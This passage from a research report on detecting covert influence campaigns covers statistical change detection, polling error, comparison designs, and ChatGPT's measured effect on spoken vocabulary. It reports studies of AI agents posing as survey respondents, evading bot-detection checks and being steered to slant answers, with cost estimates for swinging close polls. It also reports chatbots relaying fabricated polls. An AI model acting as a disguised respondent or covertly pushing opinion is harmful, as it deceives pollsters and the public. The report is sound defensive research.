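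Extra information about the start date does help. Moustakides also worked out a version of CUSUM for changes that can begin only at moments the monitor can see, as when a slant can enter a chatbot only through the release of a new model. The CUSUM score can then stay below zero, and it returns to zero only at those moments. The mean delay on a single question would fall from 25 months to between 21 and 22 if releases came at random about once a year, and to 14 if they came about once in five years. This advantage would disappear if the company could change the chatbot's hidden instructions on any day.

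All of these delays also apply only if the monitor knows which way the campaign is pushing. Otherwise it needs two scores, one for each direction, and raises an alarm when either reaches its threshold. *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian motion model* (Hadjiliadis and Poor, 2007) shows that the best rule of this kind uses equal thresholds when the possible pushes in the two directions are equally strong. Two scores produce twice as many false alarms, and compensating for that lengthens the delay on a single question from 25 to about 34 months.

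### Polling errors and trends of unknown size

Polls have other errors besides sampling error. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared the results of 608 American state-level elections between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of the campaigns. The typical error was 3.5 points, which implies a margin of about seven points either way, twice what most pollsters reported. In Senate races, the 95 per cent margins of error included the result for only 71 per cent of polls.

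If the extra error were random, doubling the standard error of each monthly poll would lengthen the 41-month wait only to about 48 months. But much of the extra error, 1.5 to 2 points on average, was common to all the polls in a race, so averaging more polls would not remove it. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters make similar errors because they often use similar methods to decide who is likely to vote.

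A shared error distorts a trend only if the error changes. Polls that are always two points too high still give the right slope. But more than 90 per cent of the people election pollsters contact do not respond, and those who do may differ from year to year. If supporters of one side gradually become more willing to answer, shifting the shared error from one point too low to one point too high over a year, the polls will rise by two points, the same rise that a year of the campaign would produce.

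These figures come from elections and do not carry over directly to other surveys. *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* (2026) relays the statistician Raphael Nishimura's caution that small, carefully designed random samples often have less total error than very large samples of volunteers. A monitor that used larger but lower-quality samples might therefore do worse. Tierney and Volfovsky also think that earlier estimates mistook some real opinion change for polling error. When they allowed preferences to change over time, they found that other models had overestimated the excess variability of polls by a factor of two to three. They still found that polls overstated support for the Democrats by about two points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

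The assumption that support has no natural trend is harder to fix. If it is wrong, an ordinary trend will look like evidence of a campaign. If support were rising naturally by one point a year, the single-question alarm would go off after about 48 months on average, instead of 120, without any campaign. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* finds that answers to most survey questions changed little over the years on record, most clearly in countries such as Mexico and South Africa. That makes "no trend" a fair first guess, but any particular question may still have one.

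The obvious remedy is to estimate the natural slope from polls taken before the suspected campaign. But those earlier years contain wandering too, so the estimated slope has an error of its own. With M months of earlier record and perfect polls, the push reaches two standard errors after T months, where

1/T + 1/M = 1/36

With ten years of earlier polls, the wait grows from 36 months to about 51. With six years, it is 72 months. With three years or less, the push never reaches two standard errors because the estimate of the old slope is too uncertain. Even a long record works only if the natural slope stays the same, and slopes can change. For example, the trend within generations on same-sex relations reversed in the early 1990s. If the campaign was already running when the record began, its effect is part of the baseline and the method will miss it.

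### Designs that cancel the wandering

Panels are a natural first improvement. With two separate samples of 1,000, the change in support has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the same 1,000 people answer twice and their answers have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. But according to FORS's *Panel surveys* (2021), a guide from a Swiss social science institute, panels are more expensive than repeated fresh samples, members are hard to keep, and researchers may have to wait for at least three rounds before the data are useful. A panel alone also reduces only sampling error, which accounts for about five of the 41 months.

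Panels become much more powerful when researchers know what each member saw, because the unexposed members can serve as a comparison group. Subtracting their change from the exposed members' change removes the wandering the two groups share. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did this for the Russian operation of 2016 by linking the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds.

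In the last month before the election, the feeds contained an average of four posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who already supported its preferred candidate. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and attitudes or voting. Their design depended on knowing which accounts were Russian, so it could test a campaign only after others had uncovered it. It would also miss effects that exposed users passed on to everyone else in conversation.

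When nobody knows who was exposed, regions can take the place of individuals, provided that the influence reaches them at different times. A chatbot feature might launch in one region a year before another, for example. If the correlation between their natural monthly movements is ρ, the difference between them wanders by

0.5 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)) points a month

With a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.32 points, and perfect polls would reveal the push in about 14 months instead of 36. With a correlation of 0.5, the comparison adds as much wandering as it removes, so it doesn't help. A synthetic control, which blends several unaffected series into one comparison, can give a closer match.

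Larger samples are worth paying for here because comparing regions replaces a problem that money can't solve with sampling error, which larger samples reduce. Splitting the monthly 1,000 respondents between the two regions would make the wait about 32 months, because the difference between the regions would have a large sampling error. With 10,000 respondents in each region, the wait would be about 18 months. The comparison fails if the operator starts everywhere on the same day, or if the campaign spreads from the first region to the second through shared media.

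Other poll questions can serve as comparisons too. Suppose investigators suspect an airline of secretly trying to turn the public against aviation safety rules. They could also track opinion on food and medicine safety rules, where the airline has nothing to gain. A general swing against regulation should move opinion on all three, while the campaign should mainly move opinion on aviation. The same formula applies, so the comparison questions must share most of their natural movement with the aviation question. Their subjects must also be different enough that the campaign doesn't affect the answers. A plane crash would defeat the comparison because it would change opinion on aviation alone, without any secret campaign.

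In the most ambitious design, investigators test whether opinion on many issues is moving in one actor's favour at once. They first write down which answer that actor would prefer to each of 100 questions, then average the movement towards those answers. If opinion on each question drifts independently, the average drifts only a tenth as much as a single question does. A push of 0.2 points a year on every question would then be as visible as a push of two points a year on one. Adding questions therefore makes a push easier to detect, whereas in the table each extra question delayed the alarm.

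Opinions on real questions do not drift independently. If the correlation between any two questions were only 0.1, the 100 questions would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The liberal lean of long-term trends is a bigger problem. Among Hout's attitude questions, 51 per cent moved in a liberal direction within generations and 11 per cent in a conservative one. Investigators who suspected an actor with liberal aims and treated each of these movements as a coin toss would find the imbalance more than seven standard deviations from what chance would produce, and would mistake half a century of ordinary social change for a campaign.

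The test is more convincing when the suspect's interests cut across familiar political lines. A company might benefit from the liberal answer on immigration, the conservative answer on taxes, and a particular answer on a technical standard that few people think about. Few natural causes would move opinion towards that mixture. Analysts have to list the suspect's preferred answers before looking at the trends, because it is easy to invent a motive afterwards for almost any pattern. A shift in the company's favour would not show that the company had covertly caused it, because its open advertising and lobbying would push opinion the same way.

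### Societies that researchers can run again

In a simulation, researchers can measure natural drift directly by leaving the campaign out. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) built populations of 30 AI agents, each a language model with its own age band, occupation and writing style. In every round, each agent read the current opinions of four others and rewrote its own. Two campaigners, one arguing for a claim and one against it, could each send 250 messages over 25 rounds, which were followed by eight rounds without campaigning. A separate language model later scored the written opinions from −1 (full rejection of the claim) to +1 (full acceptance).

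The populations' opinions shifted even when nobody campaigned. Although the starting attitudes were the same for all eight claims, average opinion fell by 0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child mortality. Opinions also converged, with their variance falling by between 29 and 45 per cent. An observer who took either a steady trend or growing agreement as a sign of a campaign would have raised a false alarm.

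Nasim and Fay could subtract the drift because they had matched runs with the same network, personas and starting attitudes but no campaign. On the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two fifths of the raw change in runs with both campaigners. The subtraction also showed that the campaigner assigned to promote the claim seemed to make agents reject it. Another model classified 97 per cent of that campaigner's messages as arguing that the claim was false. A perfect counterfactual measures the effect of what a campaign did, which may differ from what its operator intended.

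*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) adds a control in which the agents have no discussion. The difference in drift between runs with and without discussion comes from social influence, and the rest of the drift comes from the model itself. Drift away from the opinions the researchers had assigned varied among the six language models tested, which is a reason not to apply any of these drift rates to human beings. Nasim and Fay likewise describe their findings as being about artificial populations, and with only 30 agents they could detect only fairly large effects. The need for a baseline does carry over to human societies.

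A real society cannot supply one in this way, because it has a single history. Chance events differ even between runs that start identically, so Nasim and Fay used 20 runs without a campaign for each claim and 16 for each arrangement of campaigners. If country B could repeat the same years 16 times with its campaign and 20 times without, averaging would remove so much of the wandering that perfect polls would reveal the push in about four months. With only one extra run, the second history would add its own wandering and double the wait to 72 months, unless the same chance events occurred in both.

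Comparison regions and questions can replace those missing runs only to the extent that they would have moved the same way as the suspect series without the campaign, and nobody can check that once the campaign has started.

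## AI systems answering surveys: when the poll itself is false

The detection delays in the constructed example assume that a person gave every answer. Much polling now takes place online, in opt-in panels whose members sign up to answer surveys for small payments and never meet the pollster. If AI systems hold some of the panel accounts, poll results can drift while public opinion stays the same.

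### Westwood's artificial respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program to test whether an AI system could pass for a survey respondent. One part of the program reads the questions and enters the answers. The other is a language model with a fictional identity, including an age, education, income and home state, and a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Its instructions contain no guidance on particular questions.

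Survey firms screen out careless people and simple bots with attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them properly should get right. Westwood gave the program 20 of these under each of 300 identities, and it made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. Some researchers use the opposite test, a task that hardly any person could do, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7 per cent of those tasks.

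The program was also easy to steer. After Westwood added one sentence telling it never to give an answer negative towards China, the share of identities that named China as America's main military rival fell from 86 to 12 per cent. A similar instruction favouring one party moved almost all of them to that party's candidate for 2028. Their stated party affiliation hardly changed, so a pollster checking the sample's partisan balance would have found nothing wrong.

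Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents, and calculated how many fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead. Only 10 to 52 were needed because the race was close, and a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 is only 16 people. Pushing the new leader's advantage beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. Westwood estimates that each completed survey costs the operator about five cents, so 52 fake answers would have cost about $2.60, and the panel would have paid the operator for them.

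That price excludes the hard part, which is getting accounts selected for the poll. Pollsters choose whom to invite, so an operator cannot just send 52 answers to a chosen poll. If a panel has 100,000 members and the pollster draws 1,600 at random, an operator needs about 3,250 accounts to expect 52 in the sample, or fewer if real members ignore more of their invitations than the operator's accounts do. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create the accounts and have them selected, but did not test whether anyone could.

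### How many there are already

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make this gap their main objection. They distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, programs that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and programs that operate inside a commercial panel without human help. They argue that Westwood demonstrated the second, while the alarm is about the third, where an account needs a believable history and has to pass checks on devices and on unusual patterns across many surveys. One member of the group works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the competing firm CloudResearch, compares the difference to that between robbing a piggy bank and robbing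 a vault. However, *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* says most research platforms do very little to verify that respondents are human.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of how common AI respondents are in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that agents often failed and people rarely did. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of the five, while commercial agents with simple instructions failed every time. Across seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent at Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with Qualtrics at 20 per cent.

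Some of those failures probably came from people. Someone at home can look up an answer or paste in text, which the in-person volunteers could not easily do. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, looked for text that a person probably had not written. It flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific's Andrew Gordon suspects that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged Mechanical Turk answers, because those answers were very poor and chatbots that took the same survey did better than people. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check these results because Prolific has not released its detector.

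Both studies suggest that the better panels are still mostly human, but they provide less evidence about attackers with a political aim. Zhang and colleagues did find one agent that evaded the tests it was built to evade, made by an expert who knew exactly what those tests were. They are reassured that it cost $6.23 per survey to run when the survey paid $1. That would deter someone who wants to make money from surveys, but an influence operator expects to spend money, and 52 responses at that price cost $324. The price may also fall. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, point out that free models now run on an operator's own computer for little more than the cost of electricity, which makes today's low numbers of AI respondents a poor guide to the future.

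People who consult a chatbot before answering are a separate and apparently larger group. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to one third in online jobs that involve a lot of writing. If the chatbot shapes the answer as well as its wording, its slant enters the poll results whether or not it lastingly changes the respondent's opinion.

### A false trend and a hidden one

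The effect on a poll is simple to calculate. If f is the share of respondents who are fake, p the percentage of real people who say yes and q the percentage of fake ones who do, then

poll result = (1 − f) × p + f × q

error = f × (q − p)

Suppose nobody changes their mind, so real support stays at 50 per cent, but the share of fake respondents who always say yes rises from zero to 4 per cent over a year. The error grows to 0.04 × 50, or two points, and the poll climbs to 52, the same slope as the campaign in country B.

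The same fake responses can hide a real change. If true support falls from 50 to just under 48 per cent while they come in, the poll stays at 50. An operator who wants a government to believe that a policy is still popular might prefer this, because analysts would see no change to explain.

Faking country B's whole rise, from 40 to 52 per cent, would be much harder. Fake respondents would have to make up a fifth of every sample by the end. The computing would still be cheap. About 7,300 fake interviews over six years would cost $365 at Westwood's price, or about $45,000 at the price of the agent that evaded detection. But the operator would also need roughly a fifth of the panel's accounts, and the company would have good reason to notice that. Small distortions are therefore a more realistic worry than large ones, except on low-quality panels.

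Watching the share of fakes is not enough, because q can change while f stays fixed. An operator could have 4 per cent of a panel's accounts answer like everyone else for years and then switch them all to yes, which would again add two points. The error can also arise when operators have no opinion to promote. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, finds that AI-generated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers nearly universal. As more people use AI to answer surveys just to collect the payments, a poll would drift towards whatever the models tend to answer.

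A false trend of this general kind has already misled people in England and Wales, although nobody has shown that AI was involved. In 2018 a survey for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, found that 8 per cent of people there went to church at least once a month. In 2024 the polling company YouGov found 12 per cent, with an especially steep rise among the young, and the charity published the result as *The Quiet Revival*. YouGov later acknowledged, in *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, that the sample contained enough fraudulent respondents to move the main figure by a few percentage points. An unusually complicated sample design also contributed.

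When the true figure is low, a small share of fake respondents can produce a large relative rise. If churchgoing had stayed at 8 per cent and every fake respondent had claimed to go, fakes making up just over 4 per cent of the sample would have produced the entire rise. Fraudsters can have a reason to say yes even if they have no interest in religion, because that answer can qualify them for more paid surveys. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* describes an earlier test in which 12 per cent of young opt-in respondents said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. According to YouGov, fraudsters also pose as members of hard-to-reach groups because they expect to receive more survey invitations, so the error was largest among the young people in the headlines.

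The report appeared in April 2025 and the Bible Society withdrew it in March 2026. YouGov's team had rechecked the data when the story first attracted attention and found no problem. Better evidence was available from December 2025, when the political scientist John Curtice published figures from a random sample that contradicted the reported revival. Pew found no media coverage of those figures in the following three weeks.

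### What each defence costs and misses

Curtice's figures came from the British Social Attitudes survey, which draws households at random from the postal service's list of addresses. Nobody can volunteer for it, so an operator with thousands of accounts cannot use them to take part. It showed monthly Christian churchgoing falling from 12 per cent of adults in 2018 to 9 per cent in 2024. The 2018 figure is four points higher than the Bible Society's, and because the surveys' methods differ, it is safer to compare their trends than their levels.

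Address-based surveys are slower and more expensive than opt-in polls, and this one reports only once a year. The yearly schedule hinders detection of slow drift less than it might seem, because natural changes in opinion limit detection more than the number of readings does. Sample size matters more. A random sample and an opt-in poll each need about 5,000 respondents for a two-point gap between them to reach two standard errors. NatCen's *No revival in sight*, which extends Curtice's figures to 2025, gives samples of between 3,200 and 6,700 a year. The survey covers only private households, and people have mostly answered it online since 2020, so someone who receives the letter can still have a chatbot answer the questions.

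Face-to-face interviewing closes that last gap. It is also the most expensive option, because the pollster must pay for travel and for repeat visits to people who were out. Some respondents are less frank with an interviewer present, and a dishonest interviewer can invent interviews. Moving an online series back to face-to-face interviews also breaks the trend, as happened when the American General Social Survey moved from face-to-face to online during the pandemic.

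Panel companies prefer to verify their members. YouGov now checks identities, looks for duplicate accounts and follows each member over time, and reports that under 1 per cent of its British panel fail its checks. Long records are particularly useful for checking a slow shift, since a real change of opinion should appear among long-standing members as well as new ones. Westwood cautions that identity checks put people off answering sensitive questions, and that a verified person can still let a program fill in the survey. Litman's team also found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook. Harder trick questions exclude real people with less education or weaker English, which biases the sample in another way.

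Votes and official counts do not depend on surveys, so they can be used to check polls. Churches' own attendance figures, for example, were below their pre-pandemic level while the supposed revival was in the news. Such records are cheap to consult, but they exist only for things people do, and no register lists what citizens think about immigration or vaccines. Elections come years apart, and since even uncorrupted polls in American state races typically miss by 3.5 points, an election result could not reveal a two-point distortion.

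### When people believe a false poll

Someone who wants a false number in the news can invent a poll without surveying anyone. In August 2026, a firm called Median Strategies admitted to inventing two polls (Neal Rothschild, *Synthetic everything is warping America*, 2026). One had put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. The other gave Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass a lead of nearly 12 points, and Bass posted about it as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post.

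Two months later a second firm, Wedgewood Polls, made a similar confession. Innovating for the Public Good had been collecting chatbots' and search engines' answers to voters' questions about 63 races. Its report, *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), found Wedgewood's figures in 869 of about 152,000 answers, covering 15 of the races. Most of those 869 answers cited polling aggregators, which list and average other firms' polls, so the invented numbers reached voters credited to more reputable sources.

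False opinions can also reach officials directly, through public consultations. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reports what researchers call the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation, in Britain. Because anyone can respond, consultations lack even the checks that survey panels use.

Whether a false poll moves opinion depends on the bandwagon effect, people's tendency to adopt a view because they think it is popular or winning. In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014), David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra told randomly chosen groups of Americans that different shares of the public supported three policies. The figures affected people's own views, more on some issues than others. In 2015, Rebecca Morton and colleagues reported an effect in real elections. Some French overseas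 territories used to vote after exit polls from the mainland had come out. Knowing the likely result lowered turnout there by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the expected winner.

Neither study followed a slow run of slightly false polls, so the size of the effect for an operator is a guess. Suppose each extra point of published support wins over b points of real support, which the next poll then includes. A constant error of e points would eventually move real opinion by

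b × e / (1 − b)

A two-point error would move real opinion by only about 0.2 points if b is 0.1, but by two points if b is 0.5. In the second case, an operator who only wanted to keep the published figure two points above its starting level could remove about half the fake respondents as real supporters replaced them. The gap between the opt-in poll and the address-based survey would then shrink from two points to one, and an analyst who compared the two only then would underestimate how far the fakes had raised the published figure.

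## The word "delve": an AI-driven change that was measured

Outside influence on a population can show up in its vocabulary as well as in polls. The best-measured sign of such influence is a set of words that ChatGPT overused. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and its early versions wrote "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" far more often than people did. Nothing suggests that anyone intended this. A review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent with having come from training on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of what they like. It also cites an estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model.

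The signature also appears outside science and in languages other than English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI became 15.1 per cent more common in news writing between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, averaged across languages, while comparison words became 4.5 per cent less common. But writers can paste in a chatbot's sentences without adopting its vocabulary. People can't do this when talking without a script, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the words in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The figures below come from their 2026 update.

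### Scoring the words and finding unscripted talk

The researchers first had to establish which words ChatGPT preferred, without looking at whether those words had become more common in speech. They gave about 18,000 human-written scientific abstracts to three GPT models, with instructions to polish, improve or clarify the text, and compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after. If p is the share of abstracts that contain a word, the word's odds are p / (1 − p), and

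GPT score = ln(odds after editing) − ln(odds before editing)

A score of zero means editing left the word as common as it was. A score of 4 means editing multiplied the word's odds of appearing in an abstract by about 55, so a word found in 1 of every 1,000 abstracts before editing would appear in about 52 of every 1,000 afterwards. "Delve" scored above 4, higher than any other word.

For speech, Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026, and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. Because dialogue can still be scripted, three people who did not know the purpose of the study rated 399 episodes for hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections, which are rare when someone reads aloud. A classifier trained on these ratings, with about 90 per cent accuracy, then screened the rest. This left 824,634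 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

As with the missing "should" in the General Social Survey, a change in the measuring instrument could have looked like a change in people. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had switched to software that included such fillers. The researchers avoided this problem by transcribing every podcast themselves with the same software. They also checked the meanings of the words they counted, since a raw count of "swift" includes Taylor Swift and the SWIFT banking network.

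### What "delve" would have done without ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control for each word out of other words, because a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT any trend that "delve" was already following. They measured the monthly share of episodes containing each word, starting six years before ChatGPT's release. For "delve", they excluded the 20 words closest to it in meaning from the control. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", "explore" would become rarer, and comparing the two would exaggerate the effect. They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly favoured or avoided.

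From the remaining words they took the 100 whose past use had followed that of "delve" most closely, and chose the weights that made the mix fit best:

expected "delve" = 0.24 × "arc" + 0.20 × "dose" + 0.16 × "convey" + 0.12 × "trauma" + 0.11 × "Mars" + smaller shares of six other words

Each word here stands for the logarithm of its monthly frequency, and the weights add up to one. "Arc" and "dose" are included, regardless of their meanings, because their combination with the other words tracked "delve" for the six years before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the same combination gives an estimate of how often "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT. The gap between that estimate and the actual use of "delve" is the estimated effect of ChatGPT. The table shows the average gap in two periods, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

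| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The intervals come from a placebo test across words. Yakura and colleagues treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had favoured it, built a synthetic control for it, and measured how much worse the fit became after the release. In science and technology podcasts, the fit worsened more for "delve" than for any other word. Ranking first out of 101 words gives a p-value of about 0.01, the smallest this test can produce. The result was the same in a separate collection of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube,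 and the rise in the podcasts remained when the researchers removed the ten shows that used "delve" most.

The evidence is much weaker outside science and technology. The rise in business podcasts is borderline, and the sample of all categories is consistent with no rise. The study therefore shows a change among people who discuss science and technology in public, and they were probably more exposed to ChatGPT's prose than most people.

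The rise peaked around mid-2024 and then reversed. By then journalists and social media users had made "delve" notorious as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's models were using it less. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts in one of the scientific collections, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. The factor was 40 for GPT-4o, which became free to use in May 2024, and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 used the word less than human authors did. If the models had merely stopped promoting the word, its use should have returned to the counterfactual level. A fall below that level would suggest that speakers were avoiding it, but only the sample of all categories shows a clear fall, and only by a narrow margin. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, have stayed above their expected levels.

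### The other 3,534 words

"Delve" is the most famous of ChatGPT's favourites, and a famous example can mislead. Yakura and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts, fitting a line with a possible bend at the release date to each word's monthly gap:

gap = α + β₁ × (years since the start of the data) + β₂ × (years since the release, or zero before it)

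The coefficient β₂ measures how much the slope changed at the release. The gap is in base-10 logarithms, so a β₂ of 0.03 means the word's use began to grow about 7 per cent a year faster relative to its synthetic control.

β₂ averaged 0.030 for the 36 words in the top 1 per cent of GPT scores, 0.013 for the top 10 per cent and 0.004 for the whole vocabulary. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the words at random, the average for the top 1 per cent seldom exceeded 0.013. Removing "delve" lowered the actual average only from 0.030 to 0.027. Of the 36 words, 28 rose, 13 of them clearly, and eight fell, two of them clearly. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

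*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) raises the possibility that ChatGPT picked up words that were already spreading, because many of the words it favours were becoming more common in scientific writing before 2022. Yakura and colleagues addressed this with a placebo test, in which they pretended that ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months, chosen so that the following 18 months ended before the real release. The average change of slope for the top 1 per cent of words was 0.0004 at the false dates and 0.033 at the true date by the same method, and no false date matched the true one. Words that had been spreading steadily beforehand would not have started to spread faster at the time of the release.

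### A picture game with 496 people

The podcasts cannot show how the words got into people's speech, because nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues tested one possible route in an experiment. They recruited 496 people online to play a guessing game in which a chatbot described features of a picture and the player tried to pick it out from six. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or "fix" and "repair". They randomized which word each player would see, so players' existing preferences could not explain a difference between the groups.

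After each of 12 rounds, the players described the picture aloud. They used a word 61 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17 per cent of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new pictures, without the chatbot, for an imaginary human partner. The figures were still 58 and 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 players reported noticing anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

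This is strong evidence that people can pick up words from a chatbot without realising it. It does not show how long the habit lasts, because the final test came only minutes after the game. The players also had no reason to resist, since "mug" and "cup" were equally good answers.

Some podcast speakers may have picked up "delve" from other people rather than from a chatbot. In a simulation of 2,000 speakers, Yakura and colleagues added a source that always used one variant of a word and talked directly to 0.5 to 10 per cent of the speakers. The variant also spread among speakers who had no contact with the source. If opinions spread the same way, people who never use chatbots would make an imperfect comparison group.

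### Removing the advantages one at a time

Yakura and colleagues had a public start date, a single dominant model, a known signature and many words that ChatGPT barely affected. Someone running a covert campaign would try to keep all of these from investigators.

The study needed ChatGPT's release date to know which years came before any effect. If ChatGPT had been quietly available for the last two of the six years used to choose the comparison words, the synthetic control would have been fitted to part of the early rise in "delve", and the later gap would have looked smaller. Searching the data for the date would also have given the wrong answer. When the researchers tested assumed release dates across the whole record, the change of slope was largest for September 2023, ten months too late. A monitor that has to consider every possible date also needs a stricter threshold, which delays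 detection.

One model's dominance mattered because it concentrated the effect on a few words. For about 18 months, most chatbot users were using GPT-3.5. If four chatbots that each overused different words had shared the market equally, and the effect on speech were proportional to use, "delve" would have risen by 11 per cent instead of 44. The interval around the estimate extends about 20 points either way, so an 11 per cent rise would have been indistinguishable from zero. People now use many models from several companies, and those models change often. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the old signature words.

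To see what happens without a known signature, the researchers ranked all 3,535 words by how clearly their use had changed after the release, ignoring the GPT scores. The steepest falls were in "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", because people were talking less about COVID-19. "Python" and "gpu" rose with interest in machine learning. "Delve" was also among the clearest risers, but nothing in the ranking showed that its rise had a different cause from that of "python". Only its GPT score, which the researchers had calculated from a different body of text, connected it to ChatGPT.

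Investigators could in principle score a chatbot's political slant in a similar way, for instance by giving it posts to edit and recording whether the edits change the posts' stance. They would need access to the same version that the public uses. If an operator applied the slant only to certain users, or only in the month before a vote, investigators might end up testing a neutral version.

Anderson and colleagues had no comparison series that tracked how word use would have changed without AI, so they leave open whether AI caused the changes they found. They compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words of unscripted talk from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23 per cent more common on average, while 87 synonyms hardly changed as a group. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, almost the same as in the larger study, but this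 was based on only about 30 uses before 2022 and 50 afterwards, and it was not statistically significant. "Realm", another word associated with AI, became significantly rarer. "Align" became more common, possibly because podcast guests were discussing how to align AI with human values.

Even in the larger study, the comparison words may have been affected, since ChatGPT may influence the whole language slightly. This problem would be worse in a study of opinions. Yakura and colleagues could choose from thousands of words, each with 72 monthly measurements from before ChatGPT's release. Very few survey questions have a record like that, and a slanted chatbot might well change the answers to several related questions at once.

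Places without an AI tool can sometimes serve as the comparison instead of unaffected words. The petition website Change.org gave its users an AI writing tool in some countries earlier than in others. According to *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the word "implement" went from fewer than 1 in 100 petition titles to 4 or 5 in 100. Word use in the two groups of countries moved in parallel before the tool arrived, diverged while only one group had it, and moved in parallel again once both did. The AI's characteristic wording also depended on the model, because the tool produced different text when the site briefly switched to another model in 2024.

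### A changed vocabulary is not a changed opinion

In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, use of "delve" rose by about half, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra "delve" in about 80 hours of conversation. Researchers could detect such a small change because they had hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. Pollsters have no comparable data on opinions, and an influence just strong enough to show up in word counts might have no political importance.

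Adopting a new word is also easier than adopting a new opinion. Someone who starts to say "mug" instead of "cup" does not have to give up a belief, disagree with friends or vote differently. Yakura and colleagues note that people are warier of algorithms in matters tied to their identity, as many political opinions are. They suggest that more consequential associations and habits of thought might also pass unnoticed from chatbots to people, but they did not test this. The Change.org paper reports that the AI tool changed what people wrote without changing outcomes.

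Imported vocabulary is better evidence of exposure, because a community that starts using words a model uses unusually often has probably been reading or hearing that model's text, directly or through other people. An investigator could compare opinions in communities that adopted more of the vocabulary with opinions in those that adopted less, although the people most exposed to a chatbot differ from others in many ways. Finding no imported vocabulary would prove little, since a campaign can change what people think without changing the words they use.

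### Looking for narrower ideas after model updates

Qiu and colleagues tried to track opinions more directly by measuring the variety of ideas that people bring to a chatbot. If the feedback loop in their lock-in model occurs in practice, that variety should shrink, and shrink faster whenever a company replaces its chatbot's model with one trained on more recent human data.

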